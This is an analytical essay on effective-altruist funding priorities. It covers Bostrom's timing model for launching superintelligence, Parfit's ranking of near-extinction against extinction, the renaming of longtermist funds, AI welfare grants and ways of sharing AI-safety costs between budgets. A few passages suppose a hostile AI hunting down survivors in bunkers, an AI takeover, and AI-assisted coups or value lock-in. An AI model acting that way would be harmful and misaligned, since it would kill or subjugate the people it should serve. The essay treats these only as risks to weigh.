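Discounting makes the best launch date later because it shrinks the value of centuries that people would enjoy only much later. A better life after the launch makes the best date earlier, but only up to a point. Once the improvement is large enough, the date depends mainly on people's chance of living to enjoy it, and making life a thousand times better instead of ten times better hardly changes the date. The last row allows for people's reluctance to risk the years they have for a chance of many more.

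The assumption of a constant death rate affects the results more than any of these. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive are young or middle-aged. With the survival rates used for the earlier table of present lives, the best delay in the 20% case rises from eight months to about nine years, counting years of life only. Adding the discount rate and the doubled quality of life shortens it to about two years, whereas launching at once is best in Bostrom's calculation. His tables therefore make haste look better for people now alive than it is. If the risk starts at only 5%, however, launching at once is still best for them.

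### Old and young, sick and well

People now alive also have conflicting interests that an average does not show. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year and would lose more by waiting a year than they would gain from the two-percentage-point improvement in safety. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch, so would lose very little by waiting another year. Poor and sick people also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

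Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are worse off in the relevant sense and cannot wait for better odds. He also considers an opposing view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit. This view gives the young the stronger claim and makes the best launch date considerably later.

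He rejects it because he thinks the illness and loneliness that now come with old age lead people to undervalue those years, and he assumes superintelligence would cure both. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about how much anyone would risk for another thousand years.

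### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

The models so far assume that superintelligence could be launched today. Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before anyone can build it from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before it exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

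In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause lasts a little under four months if the risk starts at 20%, and about 16 months if it starts at 50%.

Bostrom also considers people who could bring the capability forward, and sums up his advice to them as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, with a 20% risk, he concludes that they should build the system immediately and then pause for 16 months. They would still deploy it almost four years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

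This advice depends on the burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no measurements, and on somebody being able to stop once the system exists. A company that has spent years racing its competitors may find stopping hard, and hurrying towards the capability could make the race worse.

Bostrom worries that a pause could go wrong. One that comes too early may look pointless and discredit later ones. A pause may also move the work to less careful developers or secret military programmes, or let computing power build up until progress resumes with a dangerous jump. It may even become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he judged that the leading companies were only a few months apart, so such a pause would be very short. He writes that his analysis does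 not by itself support any particular policy.

Better medicine would change the advice, because fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years even without superintelligence. Commenters asked why he had not put more emphasis on longevity research or on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but said longevity research had been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

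### One case on both views

On an impersonal view, people who might live later count as much as people alive now. Bostrom left that analysis for future work, but it is easy to apply to his 20% case, where the first year of waiting cuts the risk of extinction by two percentage points. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, that reduction would justify a delay of 20 million years.

If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future. Waiting is then worthwhile until another year would remove less risk than that, which takes about 160 years if safety research keeps up its pace, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. The best delay is shorter if humanity might destroy itself in some other way while it waits. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would end them, the best delay is about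 29 years.

People alive today may also be willing to sacrifice something for future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter reran Bostrom's timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for this purpose. In the 20% case, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If they would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered.

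| Whose interests count | Best delay | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's constant death rate | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive, at realistic death rates | About 9 years | 8% |
| People now alive who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy, at Bostrom's death rate | 11 years | 6% |
| Present and future people, with other dangers of 0.1% a year | About 29 years | 1% |
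| Present and future people, with no other dangers | About 160 years | About one in 100 million |

In this case, at realistic death rates, a longtermist and someone who counts only present people would both choose to wait for the first nine years or so. Waiting another 20 years would lower the risk from AI from about 8% to about 1%, but about a fifth of the people now alive would die of other causes in the meantime. The longtermist would accept those deaths to protect all later generations, but the other would not.

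If the risk from AI starts at 5%, it is best for people now alive not to wait, while from an impersonal view that assumes the same other dangers, it is best to wait about 16 years.

### Whether the model describes what people want

Jan Kulveit, a LessWrong commenter, objected that Bostrom had left out most of what people care about. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that grandparents may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

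His answer about families is reasonable, but the concession about humanity's survival is large. People now alive want humanity to continue, so a donor who counts only present people could still give that wish weight. The commenter's rerun of the model suggests that even a modest weight would add years to the best delay.

Commenters disagreed about how strongly people wish to have successors. One, habryka, imagined telling politicians that everyone would become infertile but otherwise live out a happy life. He was confident that they would call this a catastrophe, although nobody alive would die sooner. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. This evidence shows that few people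 are longtermists, but it doesn't show that they would be indifferent to having no successors, which Bostrom's model assumes.

Another commenter objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, his simplest model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find horrible. The commenter argued that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because 3% of humanity could rebuild, while extinction is permanent.

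Bostrom answered that he did not mean his simplest model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although his paper lists that figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The model shows only that launching AI raises life expectancy at any lower risk, and his later models include more factors. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a dangerous technology to develop, and he pointed out that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. But some alarming gambles are also optimal in his later models. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, with a 32% chance that everyone dies. People who reject that gamble may understand what it does to their life expectancy but think that life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximize.

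The models also leave out fates worse than death. The commenter cousin_it thought it quite likely that a few powerful people would control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would lower the highest risk at which a launch is worthwhile, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad they are.

### Whether the view should guide policy

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that Bostrom openly restricts his analysis to present people. But he calls this statement a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom make a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He is also troubled that Bostrom never discusses consent. Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of people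 on Earth to agree, though he would not require unanimity. He fears that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, will take Bostrom's paper as encouragement to go faster.

Bostrom had answered a similar charge on LessWrong. He said he did not regard the view as correct or endorse it all things considered. He saw it as one possible component of a fuller ethic, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where each moral theory gets seats in proportion to its plausibility. Philosophers often work out what a single theory implies before combining it with others, and he had done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also said people can analyse the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. When a critic predicted that others would quote the paper without its qualifications, he agreed this was plausible.

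This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but not of every sentence in the paper. In his conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that this holds only on a view he does not fully accept. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, included the abstract with its mention of a "person-affecting stance", but few readers outside philosophy will know that this means ignoring everyone not yet born.

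### What a funder can take from this

Funders can support faster safety research whether or not they count the interests of future people. Suppose the initial risk in Bostrom's basic timing model is 20%, and better research removes half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth. For people now alive, the best delay would rise from eight months to 2.6 years, the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 3%, and life expectancy would increase by about 150 years. A longtermist would welcome the lower risk just as much. Both kinds of funder also have reason to pay for better safety tests and to prepare for a short pause once a dangerous system exists.

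Longtermists and funders who count only present people may disagree about a campaign for an indefinite ban, or about limits on chips and data centres that would slow AI for decades. A longtermist could support such measures even if nobody alive today lived to benefit from superintelligence. A funder who counts only present people would need to know how large the risk is, how quickly research is reducing it and how long the delay would last. Depending on the answers, that funder might support a ban for nine years and oppose it in the tenth.

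Open Philanthropy's newer test for grants, which is how much a grant reduces the chance of a catastrophe endangering billions of people, does not settle this disagreement. The test counts the safety gained from a long delay but not the deaths from old age in the meantime. A funder who relied on it alone would side with longtermists on delay, even though the test makes no reference to future generations.

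## What the catastrophe label leaves out

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater.

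If only people now alive count, the majority is right. Out of 8.3 billion people, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion and the second would kill those and the remaining 83 million, so the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit also counted later generations. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If survivors of the first war rebuilt a world of ten billion people who each lived for 80 years, more than 10¹⁷ people could live in that time. The second war would prevent all of those lives.

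Both wars are global catastrophes, which was Barnes's first objection to the new name. A sealed refuge, for example, could let 10,000 people survive a pandemic that killed everyone else. A donor who counted only people now alive would probably prefer to pay for masks or vaccines, because the refuge would save at most 10,000 of them. A longtermist might consider the refuge the best project in the field. It would score zero on Open Philanthropy's newer test for grants, because it would not make a pandemic that endangers billions any less likely.

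### Whether the survivors would recover

Parfit's ranking assumes that the survivors of the first war would rebuild. The commenters titotal and Pablo debated this assumption in the replies to Barnes. titotal could easily imagine a virus that killed half of humanity, but not one that reached every bunker, remote village and Antarctic base, since anything so lethal would probably burn out before spreading that far. Catastrophes short of extinction might therefore be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction.

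Pablo replied that a virus could destroy humanity's long-term prospects without killing everyone, because a few thousand survivors would be vulnerable to other dangers for a long time and might have to repeat a very unlikely step in the development of civilization. titotal thought the survivors would face fewer dangers than we do, with no climate change, little ability to maintain nuclear weapons and less chance of building advanced AI. Pablo answered that the total danger over the whole recovery matters more than the danger in any one year.

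The disagreement affects Parfit's ranking. Suppose peace guarantees a long future and near-extinction leaves a probability *q* of a long future. Going from peace to near-extinction then lowers that probability by 1 − *q*, and going from near-extinction to extinction lowers it by *q*. The second drop is bigger only if *q* is more than a half.

The table shows this for different numbers of survivors, assuming that the population grows by 1% a year, that each year of recovery carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, and that humanity is safe once it regains its present size. The 0.1% figure is only illustrative.

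| Survivors | Years to recover | Chance of recovering | Bigger step for a longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 million (1%) | 460 | 63% | From near-extinction to extinction |
| 8.3 million (0.1%) | 690 | 50% | About equal |
| 830,000 (0.01%) | 920 | 40% | From peace to near-extinction |
| 8,300 (0.0001%) | 1,380 | 25% | From peace to near-extinction |

Parfit's war leaves 83 million survivors and Pablo had a few thousand in mind, so Parfit could be right about the war and Pablo about the virus. Arepo, another commenter, thought that effective altruists usually treat a catastrophe as existential only if fewer than about one person in 10,000 survives. Arepo considered them far too confident that a collapsed civilization would go on to settle space, where most of the longtermist's future people would live. If Arepo is right, longtermists should worry a great deal about catastrophes that leave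 many survivors, and they lose little by using the wider name.

Pablo also pointed out that a person or a machine might be trying to kill everyone. A hostile AI could look for people in bunkers, which a virus can't do. The difference between 99% and 100% therefore probably matters more in planning for pandemics and nuclear war than in planning for an AI takeover.

### Work that prevents no catastrophe

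Barnes's next objection would apply even if the portfolio were called "extinction risk". Humanity might survive but achieve only 1% of its potential. In that case, he reckons, preventing extinction raises the value of the future from nothing to 1%, and improving the future from "okay" to "great" could add another 99 percentage points.

In a simple model, the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the quality of the future if it does. If the chance is 80% and the quality is 1% of the best possible, one more percentage point of quality is worth 80 times as much as one more point of survival. If the quality is 50%, an extra point of quality is worth only 1.6 times as much. Barnes used 1% as an example and gave no reason to expect a future that poor. Quality may also be much harder to change than the chance of survival.

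Arepo agreed that longtermists should care about the quality of the future, but complained that they had focused on extinction well before the name changed. In Arepo's view, they had neglected ways of improving civilization's course, with little justification beyond the difficulty of thinking about such work. If that is right, the catastrophe label accurately describes a portfolio that was already too narrow by longtermist standards.

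Some of the work that the label leaves out aims to keep bad values from becoming permanent. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that advanced AI might let a society lock in its values for millions or billions of years. This could happen if one person seized control of the world, which would alarm almost anyone. But she also described a gradual version in which superintelligent AI systems build each person a private information bubble and help them never change their mind. Power could stay widely spread and nobody would have to die, but a longtermist would still have strong reason to prevent it, because later generations might be unable to correct the mistake.

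Other people worry that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, for instance because factory farming never ends. Barnes noted that preventing extinction could do harm in that case. People with this concern often work on s-risks, risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

The welfare of AI systems fits neither label neatly. If such systems can suffer, some may do so within a few years, so concern for them need not be longtermist. But Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page defines these risks by harm to humans, which leaves AI systems out. Forethought's *Project Ideas* includes both kinds of benefit, better welfare for AI systems over the next few decades and norms for treating them that could last into the very long run. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

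Concern for AI systems could even conflict with preventing catastrophe. Zabel raised this possibility in her reply to Barnes, where she imagined that the wellbeing of digital minds might come to seem more important than reducing the risk of misaligned AI. For example, safety researchers restrict, retrain and shut down AI systems, and some of this might be wrong if the systems have interests.

Barnes also listed patient philanthropy, which means investing money now in order to give more later. At a 5% return, a fund grows more than elevenfold in 50 years, which appeals to a donor who cares as much about people in 2076 as about people today. Short timelines weaken the case for waiting even for longtermists, since a fund that starts giving in 2076 cannot influence an AI transition in the 2030s. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding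 in August 2026 alone, arguing that organizations need time to hire and expand, so money is worth more to them today than in two years.

### Whether a wider name would help

Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can told Barnes that his organization would recommend a project under the heading "reducing global catastrophic risks" even if the project made sense only to a longtermist. The heading can therefore include the refuge, which a donor could support for the sake of future generations while other donors under the same heading paid for vaccines. Projects to improve the future if humanity survives would still be left out, because they don't reduce catastrophic risk, however broadly donors understand the term. Townsend, who finds longtermism very compelling, agreed that the move away from it would affect priorities.

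Stephen Clare's suggested label, "future generations", would cover more of Barnes's list. It distinguishes between a disaster that humanity recovers from and one that ends humanity's prospects, and it can include work on the quality of the future. But it would misdescribe people like Vanessa, the safety researcher who is not a longtermist, and few readers would guess that "generations" included machines.

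Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was unsure whether the name change was a mistake. He worried that people who think only about catastrophes might lose sight of how strange the future could be, and of the possibility that this century is unusually important in the longer view of history. His worry is about what people will notice, so a fund could have this problem even if it defined catastrophe broadly.

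### How much of this work needs longtermism

The omissions matter less if longtermism motivates little work of its own, as the forum post *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* argues. People who care about the near future already have reason to prevent catastrophes, and the post identifies only one plausible candidate for work that only a longtermist would do, improving the value of the far future.

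Even then, the writer thought, a longtermist needs further claims about the world. People must be able to predict an action's effects, those effects must last, and there must be a way to compare actions. People looking for actions that meet these conditions often arrive at stronger institutions, limits on the concentration of power, and keeping humanity's options open. Many people who never think about the far future want the same things.

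One commenter thought this agreement would be temporary. Even people who care only about the near future now spend less on existential risk than their own values justify, so longtermists can still find cheap projects that everyone would approve of. Once governments and other donors fund those projects, longtermists will have to turn to aims that few others share, such as making sure the future is large and keeping settlers from spreading wild animal suffering to other planets. The commenter guessed that this might take a few decades, but the rapid growth of AI safety budgets could make it happen sooner.

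MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argued that people should already be moving into these areas. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. He wanted effective altruists to take on the task of making the whole transition to a society with AGI go well. His list includes:

- AI welfare and the economic and political rights of AI systems
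- AI character, meaning how AI systems behave and what values they display
- AI-driven persuasion, and AI tools that help people reason and make decisions
- coups carried out with the help of AI, and the gradual loss of human influence
- space governance, which includes who may claim resources beyond Earth
- s-risks

MacAskill judged that, taken together, the AI-related problems outside technical alignment and biological risk matter at least as much as those two. He suggested that perhaps 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on causes outside the movement's traditional ones, rising to 30% or more. He thought an additional person would usually do more good in these areas than in technical safety, partly because technical safety had become an attractive career. Some technical safety employers offered starting pay of around $1 million a year including equity, while hardly any training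 programmes led into the other fields.

He acknowledged that these fields had few organizations able to hire, much like work on AI takeover in about 2014, so he expected most interested people to do something else until the fields matured. He also accepted that people who think an AI takeover is very likely may find his argument weak, since little else would matter until that danger had passed.

Several items on MacAskill's list do not depend on longtermism. Anyone whose government might fall to an AI-assisted coup has a strong reason to prevent one. But work on rights for AI systems or the ownership of distant planets is harder to justify to someone who cares mainly about humans alive today.

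Cotra made much the same distinction when she spoke to 80,000 Hours. She thought it right that people can now work on misaligned AI or its misuse without accepting effective altruism. But she expected effective altruists to do most of the serious thinking about whether AI systems have moral standing and how humanity should use a power to shape the very distant future. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, doubted that they would do most of the thinking about permanent values, since many people outside the movement worry about power grabs and damage to democracy. They agreed more readily about AI sentience, where the work brings little money or prestige.

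Cotra described effective altruism as an incubator for causes that are speculative and not yet respectable. People with unusual moral concerns develop a cause until it no longer depends on them, as she thinks they did with AI takeover. On this account, "global catastrophic risks" is a good name for causes that have reached that point, but a funder organized around that name may be slow to notice new ones.

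### What funders pay for

Coefficient Giving has no fund named for future generations or AI welfare. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* page lists technical safety research, governance and policy, field-building, and new projects that would matter most if timelines are short. The fund aims to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and to help society prepare for major advances in AI. The second aim is broad enough to cover much of MacAskill's list.

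Some of the work does get money or support under other headings:

- **AI character.** A recruitment post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, included better model specifications among the gaps that Coefficient Giving wanted to fill. (A model specification is a document that sets out how a company's AI should behave.) In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its staff named AI character as an area where new recruits would develop strategy.
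- **Better reasoning.** Coefficient Giving's Forecasting team invited proposals for AI that improves high-stakes decisions and planned to spend about $8–10 million. It expected only a minority of the projects to deal directly with catastrophic risks.
- **Research on the transition as a whole.** According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Coefficient Giving has evaluated and endorsed Forethought and recommends it to other donors. Forethought studies what it calls "grand challenges", which include AI-enabled autocracy, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration.

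Funding for AI welfare has been less steady. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records that Open Philanthropy gave the university about $211,000 to study AI consciousness and moral standing while the AI programme still had its old name. It made the grant under the heading of AI risk. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and stopped expanding into new ones by default. It also decided not to fund work on the moral standing of digital minds, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. By one admittedly speculative estimate in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities lost significant funding for work on digital sentience as a result.

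By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds. The catastrophe label did not change during this period, so it cannot explain both the earlier refusal and the change of mind. The main donors' willingness to support a subject mattered more than the portfolio's name.

Other funders had begun supporting work on AI welfare by then. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced fellowships and grants from Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures for work on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* later invited technical research on measuring AI welfare, along with mentorship and conferences to help the field grow. Manifund lists AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems among Macroscopic's priorities.

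EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, is also moving away from a longtermist name. Its Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a new fund with a full-time team will continue to make small, early grants of this kind. On its *Transformative AI Fund* page, EA Funds welcomes projects on "flourishing futures and digital sentience", but expects them to be a minority of grants because it anticipates fewer applications in those areas.

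So funders have not abandoned the work that the catastrophe label leaves out, and Barnes's fear looks too strong if he meant that the money would disappear. But the sums are small, since the whole budget for AI and better reasoning was less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026. EA Funds' remark about applications also supports MacAskill's claim that these fields lack people, and relabeling a fund will not fix that shortage.

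### Recruiting with one reason and acting on another

Barnes called it somewhat deceptive to recruit people with one reason while acting on another, and also worried about what those recruits would do if longtermism turned out to be false. If work on catastrophic risk is the best choice only for longtermists, impartial donors should then move their money to global health or animal welfare. But people who joined because they feared catastrophe, and who never learned to compare causes, would probably stay with catastrophic risk.

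If researchers reduced the risk from AI to one in a thousand, someone who had started working on AI safety out of fear for their family might reasonably leave. A longtermist colleague would want them to stay, because even a small chance of losing the whole future would seem too high.

Cotra's example of the standard Barnes had in mind was GiveWell's refusal to offer donation matching, in which a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give. The large donor would usually have given the money anyway, so the offer misleads the others about what their gifts achieve. GiveWell kept to this policy even though matching would have raised more money for poor people.

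But a false reason is worse than an incomplete one. AI could indeed kill people alive today, and they can act on that danger without knowing the motives of the person who warned them. Similarly, a doctor who wants fewer people to smoke because it would save the health system money does not deceive a patient by warning of lung cancer.

Barnes's objection is stronger when recruiters don't themselves believe that the danger to people alive today justifies the work they recommend, or when the unstated reason later determines what recruits do. Someone who joined to protect people alive today might end up building refuges for 10,000 survivors, or campaigning to delay AI until after everyone they know has died, without having agreed to the moral view behind those choices.

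The same problem could arise between a funder and its grantees. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* accepted that longtermism clearly mattered to how Open Philanthropy ranked existential risks against lesser catastrophes, a point it credited to Max Nadeau. This account is secondhand, but if it is still true, applicants who rely on the published test will misjudge what the funder values.

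MacAskill thinks effective altruists should worry less about their image. In his view, after FTX collapsed the movement adopted a "PR mentality" that failed even as public relations and made people less interested in finding out what is true. Since effective altruists will be controversial whatever they do, he wants them to argue openly for what they believe. Cotra explained to 80,000 Hours why such openness is harder for a large funder. Open Philanthropy once hoped to publish its reasons for rejecting grants, but it later faced opponents who looked for ways to embarrass it, and many organizations would suffer if it could no longer fund them.

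Those pressures are a good reason to keep some deliberations private, but a weaker reason to leave out a general statement of values, which would reveal nothing about any grantee. Coefficient Giving could answer much of the objection by publishing how much more it would pay to save the last 1% of humanity than to save any other 1%.

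## Whether budgets defined by moral stance can still hold AI risk

A funder that divides its money by moral stance assumes that people with different stances put different causes first. If longtermists would spend their share on AI, near-termists on malaria, and people who give weight to animals on cage-free campaigns, then dividing the money among stances also divides it among causes. The funder then doesn't have to decide how many prevented malaria deaths are worth as much as a small cut in extinction risk.

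Open Philanthropy built its three original buckets on this assumption. It gave two moral stances separate buckets only if their holders would fund different things, so longtermists who disagreed about animals shared a bucket.

AI safety does not fit into budgets divided by moral stance if near-termists want to fund it too. A funder could not simply merge its near-termist and longtermist budgets, because the two groups might agree about AI and still disagree about bed nets.

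Open Philanthropy's definition of near-termism allowed such agreement. In one version, a near-termist could count benefits to future generations up to a limit of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. The updated version of Lifland's estimate put AI safety at $2,250 per present life saved, half of GiveWell's cost. If preventing extinction counts for ten times the present lives at stake, and bed nets do not change the size of later generations, the cost falls to $225. A donor could therefore consider AI safety twenty times as cost-effective as bed nets and still belong in the near-termist bucket.

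### Barnes's cost-effectiveness objection

In November 2023, Barnes argued that this overlap creates a dilemma. If AI safety is not the best cause for people who count only present generations, the case for putting it first still needs longtermism, whatever the portfolio is called. If it is the best cause for them, he did not see why effective altruists would give to global health or animal charities at all. The choice would then depend on "just raw cost-effectiveness" rather than worldview diversification.

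Barnes asked Vanessa, the safety researcher who is not a longtermist, whether impartial donors who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by giving to AI safety than to animal welfare or global health. Vanessa said they would. Barnes asked about donations rather than careers because the best career depends on a person's talents.

A near-termist who agrees with Vanessa has a reason to fund AI safety until the next dollar spent on it does no more good than a dollar spent on bed nets. If saving a life costs $2,250 through AI safety and $4,500 through nets, a near-termist team that bought only nets would save half as many people as it could. It could not defend that choice by saying that moral views differ, because both programmes save people alive today.

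The objection does not extend to animals, although Barnes mentioned animal charities alongside global health. Open Philanthropy explained in 2018 why hens and people are hard to compare. Suppose a funder thinks a hen's life is equally likely to be worth 1% of a person's or nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a person on average, which is enough to favor spending most of the money on hens. Measured in hen lives, a person is worth either 100 hens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical, which favors spending all the money on people. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations and don't determine which unit to use, a problem that does not arise when comparing a death from malaria with a death from AI.

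Donors who accept the figures can still prefer global health if they want better evidence. Ian David Moss, replying to Barnes, described rough calculations at his organization, the Effective Institutions Project. These suggested that preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even when he and his colleagues counted only the next ten years, as long as they were comfortable with expected values and very wide uncertainty. They had not yet compared it with animal welfare. Moss thought many people had come to believe that global health was the most cost-effective cause in the near term because they forgot that a respected charity evaluator had picked it only from causes with highly developed evidence.

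If Moss is right, many donors to global health are choosing a standard of evidence as well as a moral view. The near-termist bucket had always combined the two, but AI safety can fit the moral view without meeting the standard of evidence, because it may save present lives but rests on forecasts.

### One AI grant and two budgets

Suppose a funder gives $50 million to a longtermist team and $50 million to a near-termist team. Both teams want the funder to make a $40 million grant for AI safety. The longtermists would spend the rest of their money on pandemic preparedness. The near-termists would split theirs equally between bed nets and research on a new malaria vaccine. The table compares four rules for paying for the grant, in millions of dollars.

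| Rule | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Bed nets | Vaccine research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longtermists pay | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Each team pays half | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| AI gets its own budget, taken equally from both teams | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| One budget for well-evidenced work, another for speculative work | 40 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

AI safety receives the same amount under every rule, so the choice between them matters only to the other causes.

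**The longtermists pay.** Open Philanthropy did this while it classified AI as a longtermist cause. All the money for AI comes out of what would otherwise go to pandemic preparedness, and the near-termists get an AI programme they value without contributing to it. The longtermists also choose the AI grants, which leaves a gap. The near-termists might greatly value a project to bring AI-developed medicines to poor countries quickly, but neither team would be likely to fund it.

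**Each team pays for what it values.** Compared with the first rule, splitting the bill moves $20 million from malaria to pandemic preparedness and adds nothing to AI safety, though it looks fairer. At $4,500 per life saved, the $10 million taken from bed nets would have saved about 2,200 people. The near-termists gain only if they value pandemic preparedness more than the malaria work they give up. They would have a better reason to contribute if the grant cost $70 million, because the longtermists could not then afford it alone.

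Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of problem. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) models donors with separate budgets who like some of the same projects. Donors who act alone can overlook a shared interest and reach a result they all like less than one they could have reached together. Open Philanthropy had asked academics for ways to combine its staff members' views and to coordinate with other funders.

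Brandl and colleagues recommend the Nash product rule. Each donor reports how much good a dollar does in each project. The rule then divides the pooled money to maximize the product of the donors' benefits, giving more weight to those who contribute more. They prove that no other division would help one donor without hurting another, and that each donor's money goes only to projects that donor finds acceptable.

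To apply this to the two teams, suppose that AI safety could use any amount of money and that the longtermists always prefer it to pandemic preparedness. The near-termists think a dollar for AI does a fraction *a* of the good of a dollar for malaria. If AI receives *x* million dollars and malaria receives the rest, the rule maximizes

*x* × (100 − *x* + *ax*)

The first factor is proportional to the longtermists' benefit, and the second is the near-termists' benefit. The best *x* is 50/(1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 100. If the near-termists see no value in AI safety, AI and malaria get $50 million each. If they consider a dollar for AI a quarter as good as one for malaria, AI gets $67 million. If they consider it half as good, AI gets all $100 million, even though they would still rather fight malaria.

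In that last case, the near-termists would gain by understating how much they value AI work. When they report honestly, the $100 million spent on AI is worth as much to them as $50 million of malaria work. If they reported that AI work was worthless, they would keep $50 million for malaria and still benefit from the longtermists' $50 million for AI, which they value at $25 million, for a total of $75 million. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that donors may gain by understating their interest in popular projects, and they cite a proof that every efficient rule except dictatorship is open to some misreporting of this kind. Calling AI a longtermist cause has the same effect for a near-termist team, whether or not anyone intends it, because the longtermists then pay for the AI work.

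Staff at the same funder can discuss these valuations openly, but separate funders might not. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organization behind LessWrong, helps funders who want to support the same project split the cost without committing money in advance. It has completed its first round of grants. A longtermist and a near-termist could use a platform like this to fund the same AI project without agreeing on why it matters.

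**AI gets its own budget.** The totals in the table match those for splitting the bill only because both teams gave up the same amount. If the longtermists gave up all $40 million, the totals would match the first row. A separate budget therefore doesn't settle which team pays for it, but it does affect how teams can respond to later proposals. If the next year's AI proposals are weak, a longtermist team can switch to pandemic preparedness, while an AI team can only save the money or lower its standards. If the proposals are excellent, the malaria team has no reason to look at them.

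EA Funds made a change of this kind in 2026, when it closed its Long-Term Future Fund and started the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds says the new fund will, for now, support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. It advises donors to give elsewhere if they doubt that AI will be especially transformative or will pose significant risks. These are doubts about facts, and the advice does not depend on donors' views about future generations.

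The change was only partly a matter of classification. The managers of the old Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had decided to step back, and they thought its donors had trusted them personally to spend the money. Longview Philanthropy was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, formerly the Longtermism Fund, at about the same time. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* points out that the Transformative AI Fund has a new team and a different scope, so the charity could not carry over its earlier evaluation of the LTFF. Donors who had relied on the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund to cover several catastrophic risks now have to find another way to fund work on pandemics or nuclear war.

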